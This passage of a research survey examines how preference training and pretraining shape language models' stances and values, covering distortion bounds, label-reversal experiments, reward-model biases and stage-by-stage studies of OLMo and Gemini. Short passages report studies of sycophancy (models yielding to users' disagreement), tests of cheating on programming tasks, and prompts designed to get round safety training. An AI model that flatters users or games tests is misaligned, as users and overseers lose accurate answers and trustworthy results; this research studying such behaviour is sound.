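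Real training is more complicated than this example. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the common training objectives as Borda-like, but it also cites an objection by Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig. They argue that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce a vast range of related answers and changes as developers collect more data. Raters may also see only one pair of answers to a given prompt. The reward model must then estimate the missing comparisons from similar prompts, and the Borda theorem does not cover how accurate those estimates are.

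### Bounds on the damage

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the harm to users as a whole. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any model could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the average utility they could have had.

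In their setup, each user follows a personal Bradley–Terry model and prefers x to y with probability σ(k · (u(x) − u(y))), where u is that user's utility. The number k measures how sharply users choose. (The paper calls it beta, but it has nothing to do with the penalty weight.) If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) · (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

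even with unlimited users. If people choose their least preferred answer over their favourite 1% of the time, k is about 4.6 and the limit is about 2.34. For standard training without a penalty, the worst case is higher than this limit but no higher than its square, about 5.5. DPO has the same distortion as training with a reward model, so switching between them would not help.

The penalty can make the distortion much worse. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which raters compare almost everything with one popular answer that the reference model hardly ever gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but scores the other two answers wrongly. The penalty keeps the trained model away from the popular answer, and of the other two, the model gives the one that only a tiny minority values. Distortion in such cases grows exponentially with k, and it has no limit if the developer picks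 the two answers in each pair in a correlated way. The damage here comes from favouring a very small group, so the usual method does not simply side with majorities.

These are worst cases, and the exponential one occurs only when the candidate responses are very unlike the reference model's answers. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how bad the result can be when the candidates come from the reference model, which is closer to common practice.

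*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) looks at particular groups instead of the average user. It proves a minimum gap between a model trained on everyone's votes and the ideal model for one group, measured by that group's own reward. The minimum rises as the group's share of raters shrinks, as its preferences become more distinctive, and as beta falls. The theorem assumes that rewards are linear, meaning that a score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and that the group differs more from the rest than other groups do.

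They call this an impossibility result, but some gap is unavoidable for any single model that serves groups with different ideals. Their experiments show more directly what happens to a minority. They had GPT-4 play two groups of raters and trained one reward model on both groups' choices. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was twice as large, the figures were 73% and 49%, so the model did no better than chance on the minority's choices. At ten to one, they were 72% and 42%.

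Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, ask whether the usual method meets two basic standards for voting rules. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer ranks higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some possible ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the method produces that ranking. In the example of the job abroad, the method fails the majority standard because majorities prefer A to B, A to C, and B to C, but the method puts B first.

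With linear rewards, the usual method fails both standards, even if every rater supplies a complete ranking. In the proof, two answers are nearly identical and all raters prefer the same one. The weights that best fit the raters' disagreements about other answers put these two in the opposite order, and the two are too alike for their own comparison to change the weights. An unrestricted reward model avoids this failure because it ranks answers by Borda count, which satisfies Pareto optimality. The failure therefore comes from the limits on what the reward model can represent. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical.

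### Other ways to combine the votes

Researchers have proposed several replacements for the usual rule. Nash learning from human feedback drops the single score and aims for a model whose answers raters would prefer at least half the time over those of any other model equally close to the reference model. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method's distortion matches the limit of about 2.34 whatever pairs the raters see. Ge and colleagues adapt the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many rivals they beat in majority votes, and require the ranking to respect unanimous preferences (Pareto optimality). Their version meets both of their standards, while any linear rule that uses only majority results fails Pareto optimality.

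Chakraborty and colleagues' MaxMin method sorts raters into groups. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on its new group, and repeats. Each step of preference optimisation then raises the reward of whichever group is worst off.

The table applies these rules, without a penalty, to the earlier example. The MaxMin result assumes that each group values its first, second and third choices at 2, 1 and 0.

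| Method | Raters compare A, B and C | Raters compare only A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | Trial year | Job |
| Nash learning | Job | Job |
| Copeland-based rule | Job | Job |
| MaxMin | Trial year two thirds of the time, job one third | The same |

Under Nash learning and the Copeland-based rule, the result here doesn't depend on C, because A beats every rival. But both methods tilt the model toward the majority's favourite, which is the answer the other 40% of raters like least. MaxMin gives the same result whether the groups split 60 to 40 or 95 to 5, so even a small group still affects the outcome. Its tilt depends instead on how the developer divides raters into groups and on how the groups' utilities compare, but comparisons between answers don't reveal how one group's utilities relate to another's.

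Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare the finished models with the one they started from. The MaxMin model won 57.5% of comparisons by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. The model trained with the standard method on a ten-to-one mixture won 55% and 45%. In another test, most raters wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones, and MaxMin produced reviews that were both. These gains may not carry over to a conflict between taking a job abroad and caring for an ageing parent, which may not have an answer that satisfies everyone.

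A more modest repair deals with near-duplicate answers. If raters see many slightly different versions of C, C gains weight in the other answers' averages. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes earlier work that reweights the Bradley–Terry formula to stop such copies from changing the result. Even with this repair, C's presence can still put B ahead of A.

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep the votes but have the reward model give each answer a range of possible scores, with a wide range signalling disagreement. They tested this on comparisons that mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness, without labelling which was which. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of prompts designed to get round safety training. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its range cut this to 13% in the better of two versions,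 with helpfulness accuracy two points below the ordinary model's. For contested values, though, scoring this way would strengthen the tilt towards uncontroversial answers, favouring B over A, which 40% of raters rank last.

None of these rules gives each group answers in proportion to its numbers. Personalised models might come closer, if they could infer each user's preferences and answer accordingly. The overall mix of answers could then stop favouring one group over another, but each user would get a model that leans their own way.

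### Values that never reach the labels

Better ways of combining votes can still use only the information in the votes. The strongest form of the structural claim is that having individual raters compare individual answers cannot record some values at all, so changing the raters would not capture them.

The clearest problem is that vote shares can hide how strongly raters feel. Suppose answer A is worth 0 to everyone, while answer B is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the rest. B is better on average. If B were instead worth 1 to half of them and −3 to the rest, it would be worse on average, but the vote would still split 50 to 50. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this example to prove that no method can always recover average utility from such comparisons, however many it has. In Gölz and colleagues' setup, raters choose less consistently when they care less, so their choices give some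 information about how strongly they feel, but the paper's 2.34 limit still applies.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) raises a deeper objection to methods that learn one reward. These methods assume that a person can rank any two options, and that the ranking stays the same over time and across contexts. But values can be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. Someone may be unable to rank a career against caring for a parent, yet not regard the two as equal. A slightly higher salary would decide between two equal options, but it may not decide between these.

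A single score cannot represent that state of mind, because it would have to put the better-paid job above the original job while keeping both level with staying near the parent. A rater who has to choose will still pick something, and the label will look like an ordinary preference or a random choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest rewards with several dimensions, or with ranges of numbers that leave some options unranked. They think learning a single reward suits only narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values against each other.

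A reward model reads the prompt, so it can learn that advice should change when the user mentions a sick parent. This answers part of the objection about context, but the model still cannot adjust for circumstances in the rater's life that the prompt doesn't mention. Comparing single answers also leaves out values that apply to many answers together. A rater may want the model to recommend taking the job to some users and staying to others, in fair proportion, but can only vote for one answer at a time.

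Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with standards for its role, such as those of a good assistant, instead of with preferences. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) replies that this solution is "blocked", because the standards for a role can conflict in ways that no common scale resolves. An assistant that should both respect a user's choices and protect their welfare would face this problem. The paper agrees, however, that behaviour alone cannot reliably reveal a person's values, so its reply weakens the proposed remedy but not the criticism of preference data.

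A defender of the input claim can reply that the form of feedback is also an input. Developers could ask raters how strongly they feel, let them say that two options are incomparable, or show them sets of answers. Developers can also teach some values without using rater labels. For example, they can write principles that require balance, have a model revise answers to follow them, and fine-tune on the revised answers. The structural claim therefore applies only to preference training in its usual form. But new raters would still leave out the same values if they filled in the same form and the reward model still produced one score.

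Label reversal cannot detect such an omission, because it changes only what the labels contain. If a 50 to 50 vote does not show that one side feels strongly, the reversed vote is also 50 to 50 and does not show it either. Both training runs would produce the same model, which an experimenter could mistake for evidence that the method had treated both sides fairly.

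## Experiments that keep the data and change the algorithm

The formulas above describe the model that training would produce if it worked perfectly. Real training stops after a set number of steps, so two algorithms with the same ideal solution can produce different models. Researchers can measure the difference by training copies of one model on the same data with different algorithms. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues did this with PPO, DPO and SimPO in *Value Drifts* (2025). They also changed the data while keeping the algorithm the same, so their results bear on both claims.

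### How Bhatia and colleagues measured stances

The experiments began with four pretrained models: Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. The test questions came from PRISM, a collection of prompts by people in 75 countries. The experiments used 50 questions on each of 11 disputed topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty. Each model answered all 550 questions five times, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

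A model's stance on a topic is the average of these judgements, and its drift is the change in that average during a stage of training. If support for immigration rises from 30% to 45%, the drift is 15 percentage points. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 judgements by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o for 93% of 25,000 answers, so switching to another judge would probably change the results little.

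### Two datasets for supervised fine-tuning

Bhatia and colleagues first ran supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5. Alpaca contains tasks and answers that an older OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written examples. Both datasets are mainly meant to teach models to follow instructions, but they differ in stance. Among examples related to the test topics, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

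The models soon took on the same profiles. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 points, and the share was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca raised the same model's share of neutral answers by only 1 point and its share of supportive answers by 15 points. Both runs used the same algorithm and starting model, so the difference in tilt came from the data, as the input claim predicts.

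However, WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already trained on human preferences. Of the 500 neutral examples that Bhatia and colleagues examined, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. Much of the "neutral stance" that the new models learned to imitate was therefore GPT-3.5 declining to answer. SFT can pass on the effects of an earlier model's preference training, so a strong effect of SFT data does not rule out a preference algorithm as the original cause.

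### Ordinary preference data

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, each with about 61,000 pairs. They report little or no drift in values with any of the three algorithms. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took almost the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone or style, so the labels carried little information about which stance to take.

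Some of the drifts were larger than this summary suggests. After training on UltraFeedback, support for climate action rose by 27 points with SimPO and 20 with PPO, but by only 1 with DPO, which raised opposition by 10. On immigration, SimPO added 18 points to support, while DPO added 2 to support and 10 to opposition. The same pairs produced different tilts under different algorithms. Style may be part of the reason. For example, if the preferred answers gave more detailed advice, a model could learn to give such advice on climate change, and most of it supports action.

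### Reversing the labels in practice

To find out whether the algorithms could move values when the data gave them a clear signal, Bhatia and colleagues made a new dataset.

1. They collected 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF.
2. They had a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write two answers to each prompt, one supporting a position and one opposing it.
3. In one version of the data they marked every supporting answer as preferred, and in the other every opposing answer.
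4. They trained the same fine-tuned models on each version with PPO, DPO and SimPO.

The table shows how the smallest Llama model's stance on immigration changed, in percentage points, after SFT on WildChat.

| Algorithm | Preferred answers | Support | Neutral | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Supporting | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| PPO | Opposing | −2 | −6 | +8 |
| DPO | Supporting | +53 | −51 | −2 |
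| DPO | Opposing | −6 | −40 | +46 |
| SimPO | Supporting | +15 | −12 | −3 |
| SimPO | Opposing | −6 | +5 | +2 |

PPO hardly moved the model in either direction. DPO moved it a long way in both, and SimPO moved it modestly towards support but hardly at all towards opposition. (The main text of the paper gives the 46 points as a gain in support, but the appendix shows that opposition rose and support fell.)

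Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies a stance the model already leans towards and moves it only part of the way towards the opposite one. The figures for immigration, 53 and 46 points, fit that conclusion, but the gap is small. The averages across all 11 topics in the appendix fit it less clearly. Each figure below is the average change in the stance that the labels favoured, again after SFT on WildChat.

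| Algorithm | Llama 3B, supporting preferred | Llama 3B, opposing preferred | Qwen 4B, supporting preferred | Qwen 4B, opposing preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | +5 | −2 | +1 |
| DPO | +42 | +49 | +44 | +23 |
| SimPO | +17 | +1 | +15 | 0 |

DPO moved Qwen almost twice as far towards support as towards opposition, but it moved Llama slightly further towards opposition. On abortion, DPO raised Llama's support by 84 points with one set of labels and its opposition by 90 points with the other. An algorithm with a strong built-in bias towards one side of that question would be very unlikely to produce both results.

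### Where the asymmetries come from

A model's starting stance can make equal pushes in opposite directions look unequal. Suppose a model supports a policy in 30% of its answers and opposes it in 5%. Multiplying the odds of support by ten raises support to 81%, a gain of 51 points, while doing the same for opposition raises it only to 34%, a gain of 29 points.

The death penalty is a useful test because the models started with more opposition than support on this topic. With DPO, Llama gained 30 points of support under one set of labels and 81 points of opposition under the other. Qwen gained 16 points of support and 50 of opposition. The larger move was again in the direction the model already leaned. This suggests that DPO's asymmetry depends on the model's starting stance rather than on a general preference for supportive answers.

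The pattern has exceptions, partly because a stance that is already common has little room to grow. Llama supported gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights in at least a third of its answers before this training, yet DPO added 42 points to support and 61 to opposition. Changes in log-odds would show the strength of the training's effect more clearly than changes in percentage points.

Bhatia and colleagues instead attribute the asymmetry to DPO's learning signal, which they write is strongest when the reference model already gives the preferred answer a fairly high probability. DPO's formula does not support this, at least at the start of training. The trained model and the reference model are then identical, so the formula gives every pair the same weight, however probable its answers are.

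Their account of beta in DPO also conflicts with the formula. They write that a smaller beta keeps the model closer to the reference model, and they report test runs that agree. But in the formula's ideal solution, a smaller beta allows a larger shift, as they describe for PPO. One possible explanation is that beta also scales the size of DPO's updates. In a short run, a small beta might then slow the shift even though it allows a larger one in the end.

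The labels in each version of the data are unanimous, unlike the 60 to 40 split discussed earlier, so the ideal reward gap is infinite and the ideal model never gives the rejected stance at any beta. The partial moves in the tables therefore show how far training had got when it stopped. Most of DPO's gains came at the expense of neutral answers, although the pairs contained few of them. DPO's loss depends only on the odds between the two answers in a pair, so it does not directly determine how many neutral answers remain.

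SimPO's results come closest to a content tilt. It raised support when the labels favoured support but barely raised opposition when they favoured opposition. On at least six of the topics, including abortion, climate action and labour rights, support is the progressive position, and Llama's five largest gains under SimPO were all on such topics. The starting stance cannot easily explain this, since Llama was neutral in at least 86% of its answers on abortion before training, yet SimPO added 43 points to support and none to opposition.

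The answers themselves may explain part of the difference. In one published example, the answer meant to oppose climate action recommends "balanced approaches that support economic growth and innovation", which many readers would consider moderate. If the opposing answers were generally milder, reversing the labels would reverse the signal but weaken it. The models may also have kept a lean from pretraining that their neutral answers concealed. DPO raised opposition to abortion by 90 points using the same pairs, so the data did not prevent a model from learning the opposing stance.

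### What the comparison left unmatched

DPO's learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was twenty times that of PPO and SimPO (0.00001 against 0.0000005). Bhatia and colleagues used the settings earlier work recommends for each algorithm, so they compared the algorithms as engineers commonly use them. They attribute SimPO's small drifts to its target margin, the amount by which the preferred answer must beat the rejected one before updates shrink. Changing the margin made little difference, and they conclude that the method itself keeps drifts small. SimPO's learning rate, much smaller than DPO's, could also explain the small drifts.

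How much PPO changed a model's values also depended on where training started. After SFT on Alpaca, which had made the models more supportive, PPO with reversed labels raised opposition by 36 points on average and by 54 on economic policy, while DPO raised it by 27 on average. PPO therefore does not always preserve the values a model learned in SFT, and it can shift them further than DPO does. These figures may be wrong, because the appendix lists identical drifts for Llama and Qwen from this starting point, and at least one of the two sets is almost certainly an error.

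Some topic names were also ambiguous. GPT-4o judged whether answers supported "family and relationship values". In the training data, the supporting answers defended non-traditional relationships and the opposing ones defended traditional families, but a judge could reasonably count a defence of the traditional family as support for family values. When DPO trained Llama on the opposing answers, measured support on this topic rose by 18 points and opposition by 20. The results for racism and elections were similarly odd. Without these three topics, DPO's averages are 53 and 58 points for Llama and 50 and 28 for Qwen, so the overall pattern remains.

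### Values at each stage of OLMo 3

The Allen Institute for AI releases the training data for its OLMo 3 models and a copy of each model from every stage of training, so outsiders can see when a value changes and look for the cause in the data. Sun, Conmy and Engels studied the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*. A longer account, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, describes the test, which used 43,960 questions that each set two of 265 values against each other. A language model judged which value each answer favoured, and a Bradley–Terry model ranked the values from these judgements.

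The ranking changed most during SFT on ordinary assistant answers and during DPO, and very little during reinforcement learning, where OLMo's rewards came from tasks with checkable answers. Safety-related values rose in SFT and fell in DPO. The DPO result differs from the finding that standard preference data change little, but OLMo's developers had used different preference data, and the test measured something else. Sun and colleagues found that most of the change during DPO came from the model refusing less often, which can look like a change in dozens of values at once.

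They could also predict much of the change before training. For each pair, they compared the model's internal activity on the preferred and rejected answers and checked how closely the difference aligned with each value. Their predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.74, which suggests the direction of the drift was already in the data. But most of the drift was a change in refusals, so the method may have detected little else.

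The researchers also ran DPO on 16,000 of OLMo's preference pairs, then repeated it with the labels swapped. The swapped labels made the model safer and changed its values more than the original labels did. SFT had already made the model safer, so the larger change was again in the direction the model already leaned.

Another run shows that labels alone do not determine which way a model changes. Training on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, where the preferred answer is the safer of the two, made the model less safe, because even the preferred answers were much less safe than those the model would have given itself. An experimenter who reverses labels therefore needs to know how both answers compare with the model's own.

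Different algorithms may move similar groups of values together. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four base models to follow single values from Anthropic's constitution, using SFT in some runs and DPO in others. They measured how similar the values' internal representations were. For each base model, the pattern of similarities after SFT correlated with the pattern after DPO at between 0.82 and 0.89, even though the two methods used different data. Internal similarity only partly predicted behaviour, correlating at about 0.45 with how training on one value changed a model's adherence to others.

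Preference training can still strengthen a lean that began in SFT. *RoleConflictBench* (2025), which tests models on conflicts between social roles, includes results for the older OLMo 2. In family scenarios, the base model favoured benevolence 37% of the time, the SFT model 64% and the final Instruct model 83%. This is hard to reconcile with the view that SFT settles a model's values, but the later stages used new data as well as new algorithms, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

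### SFT and safety in Gemini

Experiments on large commercial models can check results from small open ones. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied SFT with Gemini's usual data to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained. They compared these models with the released versions, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating on programming tasks, and the researchers also examined responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts.

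The two sets of models scored very similarly, so the later stages apparently changed these traits little. This surprised Engels and colleagues, who caution that it may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. The tests measured safety, not positions on contested values. The experiment also left out the later stages' data and algorithms together, so it doesn't rule out that those algorithms might have had more effect with different data.

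In a follow-up post, the same team at Google DeepMind reports that removing the SFT examples that display a trait often works surprisingly poorly as a way to remove the trait from the model. An unwanted lean can evidently remain after its most obvious examples are removed, so counting stances in a dataset, as Bhatia and colleagues did, may not reveal everything a model learns from it.

### Where diversity disappears

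If the distributional version of the structural claim is right, preference optimisation should narrow the range of a model's answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked this narrowing in three lines of OLMo 3. The Think line is trained to reason at length before answering, and the Instruct line is trained to answer directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order, but on different data. The RL-Zero line skips SFT and DPO. They generated 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

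| Line | Change in SFT | Change in DPO | Change in reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

DPO removed far more of the base model's diversity from Instruct than from Think, which had little left to lose by then. The effect of SFT also depended on the data. It reduced diversity in the Think line, which imitated answers from only two models. The Instruct line started from the Think model after SFT and trained on examples from a wider range of sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity.

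The gain in Think's last stage was small even though its developers used a version of GRPO with no penalty for departing from the reference model. Sinha and colleagues proved that maximising average reward without such a penalty eventually makes a model collapse onto a few answers. Think did not collapse in this way, perhaps because the run was too short or because the model's answers had already narrowed so much.

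Karouzos and colleagues also tested the models on PRISM, where Think lost 78% of its diversity. This figure measures how similar the answers were as text, but similarly worded answers can give opposite advice. In a separate test of logical consistency, Think's answers still tended to contradict one another, more so than Instruct's. The researchers could not tell whether these contradictions reflected several points of view or incoherence.

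Average scores can also hide changes. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 741 saved versions of models from 30 lines of training. They gave each model a short moral scenario and a verdict it had supposedly reached, then had a user disagree. OLMo 3's tendency to give in rose sharply when its developers added instruction data late in pretraining, before preference training began. Later training changed the average tendency by a median of only 11 points, up or down.

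But the questions on which the models gave in changed a great deal. For six released models that had been through DPO and shared a base with others, Huang and Cai scored how well an earlier version, or another model from the same base, predicted these questions, with 1 as a perfect score. When the user stated an opposing opinion, each model's own DPO version scored at least 0.85, another model trained from the same base at most 0.44, and the base model at most 0.15. The base model predicted better for five OLMo 3 models that had gone straight to reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO, scoring between 0.33 and 0.94 across all the kinds of pressure tested. Bhatia and colleagues averaged their results over 50 questions per topic, so a stable average in their study could also hide large changes on individual questions.

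## Experiments that keep the training data and change the starting model

A reward model is usually a language model that a developer has retrained to give scores instead of text. It starts with what the language model learned, including its leanings. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined whether those leanings survive training on preference judgements. If they do, a reward model trained on new raters' judgements will still have them.

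### Scoring every word as an answer

Christian and colleagues give a reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and have it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, so the result doesn't depend on which answers a model writes. In an earlier study that used this method, a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest. Another, built on Meta's Llama, scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

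To test whether this contrast went beyond two words, the researchers used word lists that psychologists had validated for two broad kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as freedom, success and ability. Communion covers relationships, with words such as love, family and friendship. For each reward model, they ranked the words by score and compared the median ranks of the two lists.

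The question had 54 wordings, half about the best thing and half about the worst. The negative wordings are a useful check because a model that gave high scores to common words regardless of the question would rank the same words highly in both halves. If the scores reflect values, the order should reverse between the halves.

### Ten public reward models

Christian and colleagues tested ten leading public reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. When ranking words for the best thing, the Llama-based models placed agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. Both differences reversed when the models ranked words for the worst thing.

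The groups' averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (effect sizes of 0.40 to 0.43). If the ranks followed bell curves, a random result from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the groups overlap a good deal. The contrast was clearer among the highest-scoring words. On average, the Gemma group's top ten contained five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama group's contained 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. The Llama group therefore leaned towards agency only compared with the Gemma group. The study did not compare either group with a human population, so it can't show which is closer to people's values.

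A second set of word lists, for five moral themes, gave less consistent results. Gemma-based models ranked words about care higher as the best thing and lower as the worst than the other group did, as a difference in values would predict. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the group that ranked the words higher as the best thing also ranked them higher as the worst. Those results may reflect how the models score certain words in general.

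The public models differed in size, data and training methods as well as in starting model. Three of the four Gemma models had 27 billion parameters, while no Llama model had more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same contrast in the language models themselves. They compared the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B gave to 82 nouns from the agency and communion lists, and found the contrast in both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned versions.

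They also measured the contrast without choosing a word list in advance. The formula for the ideal trained model, p(y) = q(y) · exp(r(y)/beta) / Z, can be solved for the reward:

r(y) = beta · ln( p(y)/q(y) ) + constant

Any two models can therefore be treated as if preference training had turned one into the other, and the formula gives the reward that would have done it. Used directly, it gives extreme scores to junk tokens that neither model would ever produce. Christian and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

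½ · ( p(y) + q(y) ) · ln( p(y)/q(y) )

With Gemma 2 2B as q and Llama 3.2 3B as p, "Freedom" ranked first among 85,517 tokens and "Love" ranked second to last, above only a formatting mark. The researchers then compared Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters with Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairs, and the gap generally grew with model size, though this comparison used a single question.

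### How much preference data it takes

In the controlled experiment, Christian and colleagues trained new reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. Some runs used Skywork, a dataset of about 77,000 pairs. The others used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback, which does not overlap with Skywork.

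On Skywork, the gap between the two reward models narrowed at first, then stabilised about a third of the way through training without closing. Each model had moved towards the other. The Gemma model's score for "choice" rose and its scores for "neighbors" and "volunteers" fell, while the Llama model's scores for "families" and "marriages" rose and its score for "decision" fell.

Longer training on the same pairs would probably not have closed the gap, but more pairs helped. It took roughly 100,000 or more to mitigate the gap, and their source mattered little. The two standard datasets that Bhatia and colleagues used are smaller than that, while Meta's set of comparisons for Llama 2 is far larger, so the problem may be more serious for developers who rely on public data.

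The figure of 100,000 is only a rough guide because it comes from two small models and two kinds of value, and other starting models can behave differently. In an exploratory test, a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma model did. Its gap with the others did not narrow with training on Skywork and, if anything, seemed to widen. The gap also remained after training on 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. Christian and colleagues also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Retraining the whole model might have changed it more.

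One public pair of reward models, built on Llama and Gemma, still had a striking gap after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. But their developers used a method that deliberately preserves the starting model's ability to generate text, and Christian and colleagues suggest that it may have preserved the starting model's leanings too. The choice of algorithm may therefore have helped an inherited lean survive, so this result doesn't show that 630,000 preference pairs are too few to remove one under ordinary training.

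### From the reward model to the answers

In training with a reward model, a starting model's lean can affect the final answers in two ways, because developers build both the reference model and the reward model from existing language models. Let g be the reward gap that the raters' votes justify, and d the extra gap that the reward model has inherited. The ideal trained model then has the log-odds

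ln( p(A)/p(B) ) = ln( q(A)/q(B) ) + ( g + d ) / beta

A small beta reduces the effect of the reference model's lean but magnifies the reward model's lean. Suppose raters split evenly between the job abroad and staying near the parent, and the reference model gives both answers equally often. The reward model has an inherited gap of 0.1 in favour of the job, so it predicts that the job will win 52.5% of votes. The trained model recommends the job 52.5% of the time with a beta of 1, 73% with a beta of 0.1, and 88% with a beta of 0.05.

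Christian and colleagues therefore say that changing the penalty solves only half the problem. Preference matching would remove the reference model's influence here but still give the job 52.5%, because it can't separate the inherited part of a score from the part that came from raters.

### Truth and kindness

In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025, earlier titled *Inside you are many wolves*), Murthy, Zhao and colleagues did eight training runs, one for each combination of starting model (instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B), feedback data (UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF) and algorithm (DPO or PPO).

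Murthy and colleagues took their test from a psychology experiment on polite speech. In one example, someone asks how their cake tasted, and the model is told that the person answering would give it one star out of five. The model then chooses what that person would say from eight phrases, such as "not amazing". They used many such choices to estimate how much weight a model gave to conveying the truth, to making the listener feel good, and to appearing honest or kind.

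Qwen gave more weight to the truth than Llama did with both datasets and both algorithms. Both models gave more weight to the truth when trained on UltraFeedback, which rewards truthfulness and following instructions, and more weight to the listener's feelings when trained on HH-RLHF. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the two models' profiles did not converge.

DPO and PPO gave similar results on most measures. The exception was Murthy and colleagues' estimate of how much a speaker wanted to appear informative rather than kind, on a scale from 0 (purely kind) to 1 (purely informative). All four PPO runs ended at about 0.7. DPO left Qwen near 1 and Llama closer to the kind end, though still mainly informative.

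The shared value of 0.7 in the four PPO runs could come from PPO itself pulling models towards a particular balance of values, as the structural claim would predict. It could also come from the reward model, ArmoRM, which all four runs used. ArmoRM, one of the ten reward models that Christian and colleagues tested, had learned from parts of both datasets, and its developers built it on Llama 3. Its training data could therefore have produced the shared value, or it could have inherited a lean from Llama 3. Repeating the PPO runs with a reward model built on Gemma would help to separate these causes.

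### Cognitive biases as an analogy

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) used a similar crossed design to study cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. The researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They trained each combination with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples, and tested the resulting models for 32 biases.

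Most tests compared answers to two versions of a question. In the anchoring test, for example, the model had to choose what share of resources to allocate to a project. In one version, it first had to say whether the share should exceed 74%. A model with an anchoring bias gives a higher share in that version. The difference between the answers is converted to a score from −1 to 1, where 0 means no systematic bias.

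Itzhak and colleagues then checked whether models with the same pretraining had more similar scores than models with the same instruction data. They mainly used the silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separate groups and near 0 for groups that overlap. It was 0.104 when they grouped models by pretrained model, 0.028 by dataset and 0.014 at random. When they used scores for individual scenarios, the gap was smaller, with 0.066 for pretrained model and 0.034 for dataset, both statistically significant. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

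The pretrained model mattered more than the dataset, but even 0.104 is a low score, so the groups overlapped heavily. Random seeds also had large effects on individual biases. One combination of OLMo and Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias across its three seeds, so a study with one run per condition could have reported a bias in either direction.

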